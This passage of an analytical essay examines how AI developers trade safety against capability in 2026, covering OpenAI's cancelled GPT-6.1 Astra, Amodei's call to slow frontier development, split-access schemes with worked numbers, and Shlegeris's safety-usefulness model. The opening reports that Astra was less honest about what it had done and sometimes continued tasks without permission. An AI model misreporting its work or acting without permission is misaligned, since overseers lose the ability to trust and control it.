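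Days later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

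Neither model dominated the other, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and GPT-6 Astra was safer. Jain's wording suggests OpenAI chose between them by setting a minimum level of safety. The comparison with the predecessor may mean this minimum rises with each release, so that a new model has to be at least as well behaved as the last one. Such a rule would stop a company from giving up a little safety each time, but it would not help if the first model was already too dangerous.

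Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it. The comparison supports a firm limit but is less helpful in deciding where to set it, because carmakers do sell cars with some risk of brake failure.

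OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the attack. The revision is needed in any case, because rules that apply mainly at release can't prevent a model from doing harm during training or testing.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about slowing down. OpenAI was pausing work, while Anthropic maintained that its safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

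Support for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing that developers must slow capability growth now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gave AI's rapid progress since the summer as one reason.

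Amodei's essay weighs costs against benefits more openly than the company policies do. It describes the diseases that AI could help cure, including one that killed Amodei's father a few years before a cure arrived, and treats both stopping and rushing as harmful. It argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under Binder's condition for delaying a launch, with background mortality of 2.5 percent a year, a two-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80 percent to more than about 84 percent. Someone who accepts that a slowdown would "greatly reduce" a 20 percent risk of failure should therefore support it, even if they count only people alive today.

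The essay has a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others. It would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems to check its safety measures and report incidents. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* collected the first responses. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported slowing down. President Trump refused because he wanted the US to keep its lead over China, and a Chinese government spokesperson complained of fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security company, said slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

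Dave Karpf objected that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because bank regulators have government penalties behind them.

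In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the theory that companies invent the dangers of AI to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. Many of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to run. Researchers without company ties are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

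This is good evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but Karpf's argument holds even if it is. A company in the lead has more to gain than a company in third place from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, and it may sincerely prefer the version of a slowdown that suits it. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the terms of a proposal, such as who does the checking and what happens to a company that fails, but it isn't evidence that slowing down is a bad idea.

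The opposite incentive also seems stronger. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than 7 trillion dollars in AI spending over five years. Developers will have to earn that money back by staying ahead of competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Amodei's first step leaves Anthropic free to keep doing that.

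In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to follow them. Laws would partly meet Karpf's demand for penalties, depending on what they required.

### Splitting access

A developer can give different users different levels of access to a model. Anthropic sells one model as Fable, which has strong safeguards, and as Mythos, which is available only to approved users. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, then include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

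A developer can also split access by giving approved users a less restricted version of the model. Suppose that releasing a model without special safeguards scores 100 for capability and 0 for safety. Strong safeguards raise safety to 70 but lower capability to 75. Of the 25 points lost, 20 come from restricting legitimate specialists, such as security researchers, and 5 from harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. If the developer approves three quarters of the specialists for the less restricted version, capability rises to 90. If it also approves 7 percent of would-be attackers by mistake, and harm is proportional to the number of attackers with access, safety falls to about 65.

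| Plan | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| One version, no special safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| One version, strong safeguards | 75 | 70 |
| Split access | 90 | 65 |

Giving a random 60 percent of users the unrestricted version would also score 90 for capability, but only 28 for safety. Split access does better because the developer knows something about its users. If it approves a share $b$ of specialists and a share $a$ of attackers, split access is safer than a random mix with the same capability whenever $a < 0.8\,b$, which even mediocre vetting achieves.

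Vetting offers less protection against catastrophes that need only one attacker. If 20 attackers apply separately and each has a 7 percent chance of approval, the developer has only a 23 percent chance of rejecting them all. Vetting must then be nearly perfect, or the less restricted version needs strong safeguards of its own.

Early access can also give defenders a head start. Suppose defenders use the model to find and fix flaws, which reduces the remaining flaws at a continuous rate $r$. Attackers get the model after $h$ months and do harm in proportion to the flaws that remain. If $H$ is the harm they would do with no head start, and $D$ is the monthly cost of making everyone else wait, the total loss is

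$$L(h) = H e^{-rh} + D\,h, \qquad h^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{rH}{D},$$

where $h^*$ is the best head start. If defenders fix 30 percent of the remaining flaws each month, $H$ is 10 and $D$ is 0.5, the best head start is 5.5 months. By then, 14 percent of the flaws remain.

Offering the public a safeguarded version in the meantime reduces the loss from waiting. If that version provides four fifths of the model's benefits, $D$ falls to 0.1, the best head start grows to 10 months, with 3 percent of the flaws left, and the total loss drops from about 4.2 to 1.3. But if attackers can get an equally good model from another company after four months, holding back any longer achieves nothing. The value of a head start therefore depends on the developer's lead over other companies. It also depends on whether defenders install the fixes they find.

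The single number $D$ also doesn't show who has to wait. Suppose ordinary users receive 70 percent of the model's benefits and approved specialists 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent is split evenly between specialists who fail the vetting and organisations that need their own copy of the weights, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company. If the developer splits access and withholds the weights, the last two groups lose all their benefits during the wait, while the other four fifths of the benefits still arrive on time. If the developer gives these losses double weight because the people affected have few alternatives, the best head start shrinks from 10 months to about 8.

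### When developers trade efficiently

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris tries to explain when a developer will choose good safeguards. Shlegeris assumes the developer will give up only a certain amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either invent better techniques, which move the frontier outward, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing the safety budget.

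This model fits a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but has to hurry because of a rival. It also fits some companies that care less about safety, if people who do care can bargain with them. For example, valuable employees might threaten to leave unless the company makes changes up to a certain total cost. Since the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that remove the most risk for that cost.

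The model breaks down when the company is trying to satisfy someone with different beliefs, such as a regulator, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose a company will accept a slowdown of at most 10 percent and has three possible safeguards, with invented figures:

| Safeguard | Slowdown | Risk removed | Easy for outsiders to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 4% | 4 points | No |
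| Isolating training from the internet | 6% | 3 points | No |
| Publishing a large set of refusal tests | 10% | 1 point | Yes |

An efficient developer picks the first two measures and removes seven points of risk. A company that mainly wants to reassure outsiders picks the third and removes one point. Raising that company's budget to 20 percent might not help, because the outsiders are already satisfied. Shlegeris concludes that safety advocates should sometimes push for particular measures that outsiders can verify and that work even if the company isn't very committed to them.

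The release of GPT-5.6 shows how government pressure can affect a company's release decisions. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed US government clearance. This may have kept the model from some dangerous users, but a government may also choose customers for political or commercial reasons. OpenAI would have had to comply either way, so we can't infer from this decision how much it thought the restriction improved safety.

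Shlegeris is also sceptical of legal limits on total risk, which bears on the proposed monthly caps. In theory, such a limit would make companies choose efficiently, because they could meet it in whatever way cost least. But Shlegeris expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a company passed an official assessment against a low cap, Shlegeris would therefore suspect the assessment. This suspicion depends on Shlegeris's high estimate of the risk, but assessments would be a concern at lower levels of risk too, since a company under a cap gains from any method that lowers its estimate.

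### What a decision reveals about the exchange rate

None of these companies has published a rate at which it trades safety against capability. An analyst can try to infer a company's rate from its decisions, but each decision only sets a bound on it. If a company weighs safety gains against delay, pausing shows that it valued the expected gain in safety at least as much as the lost time, and restarting shows that it thought the gain from waiting longer would not justify the delay.

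OpenAI's two-week pause shows how hard it is to infer from a company's decisions how it weighs safety against speed. In Gan's race model, a company accepts 8.3 percentage points of extra cumulative hazard to finish a month sooner. At that rate, OpenAI should have paused for two weeks only if it expected to remove at least 3.8 points or so of hazard. But it published no estimate of the hazard before or after the pause. It also continued some research during the pause, so it may have lost less than two weeks. And it had its reputation and a planned share sale to protect, so it might have paused even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

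A company with a firm limit would also pause, however much capability it gave up, so we can't infer an exchange rate from its decision. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra could reflect either a firm limit or an exchange rate. Suppose releasing it would have added 5 points of capability over GPT-6 Astra and taken away 3 points of safety. A developer that values a point of safety at two points of capability would cancel it, because the lost safety is worth 6 points of capability. So would a developer with a minimum that the model failed to meet. If there were no earlier model to sell and cancelling meant giving up 50 points of capability, the first developer would release the model and the second still would not.

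OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it gave up relatively little by cancelling the update. It would be a harder test of whether OpenAI's bar is a real limit if a model failed by a similar margin when a rival had just moved ahead and OpenAI had nothing comparable on sale.
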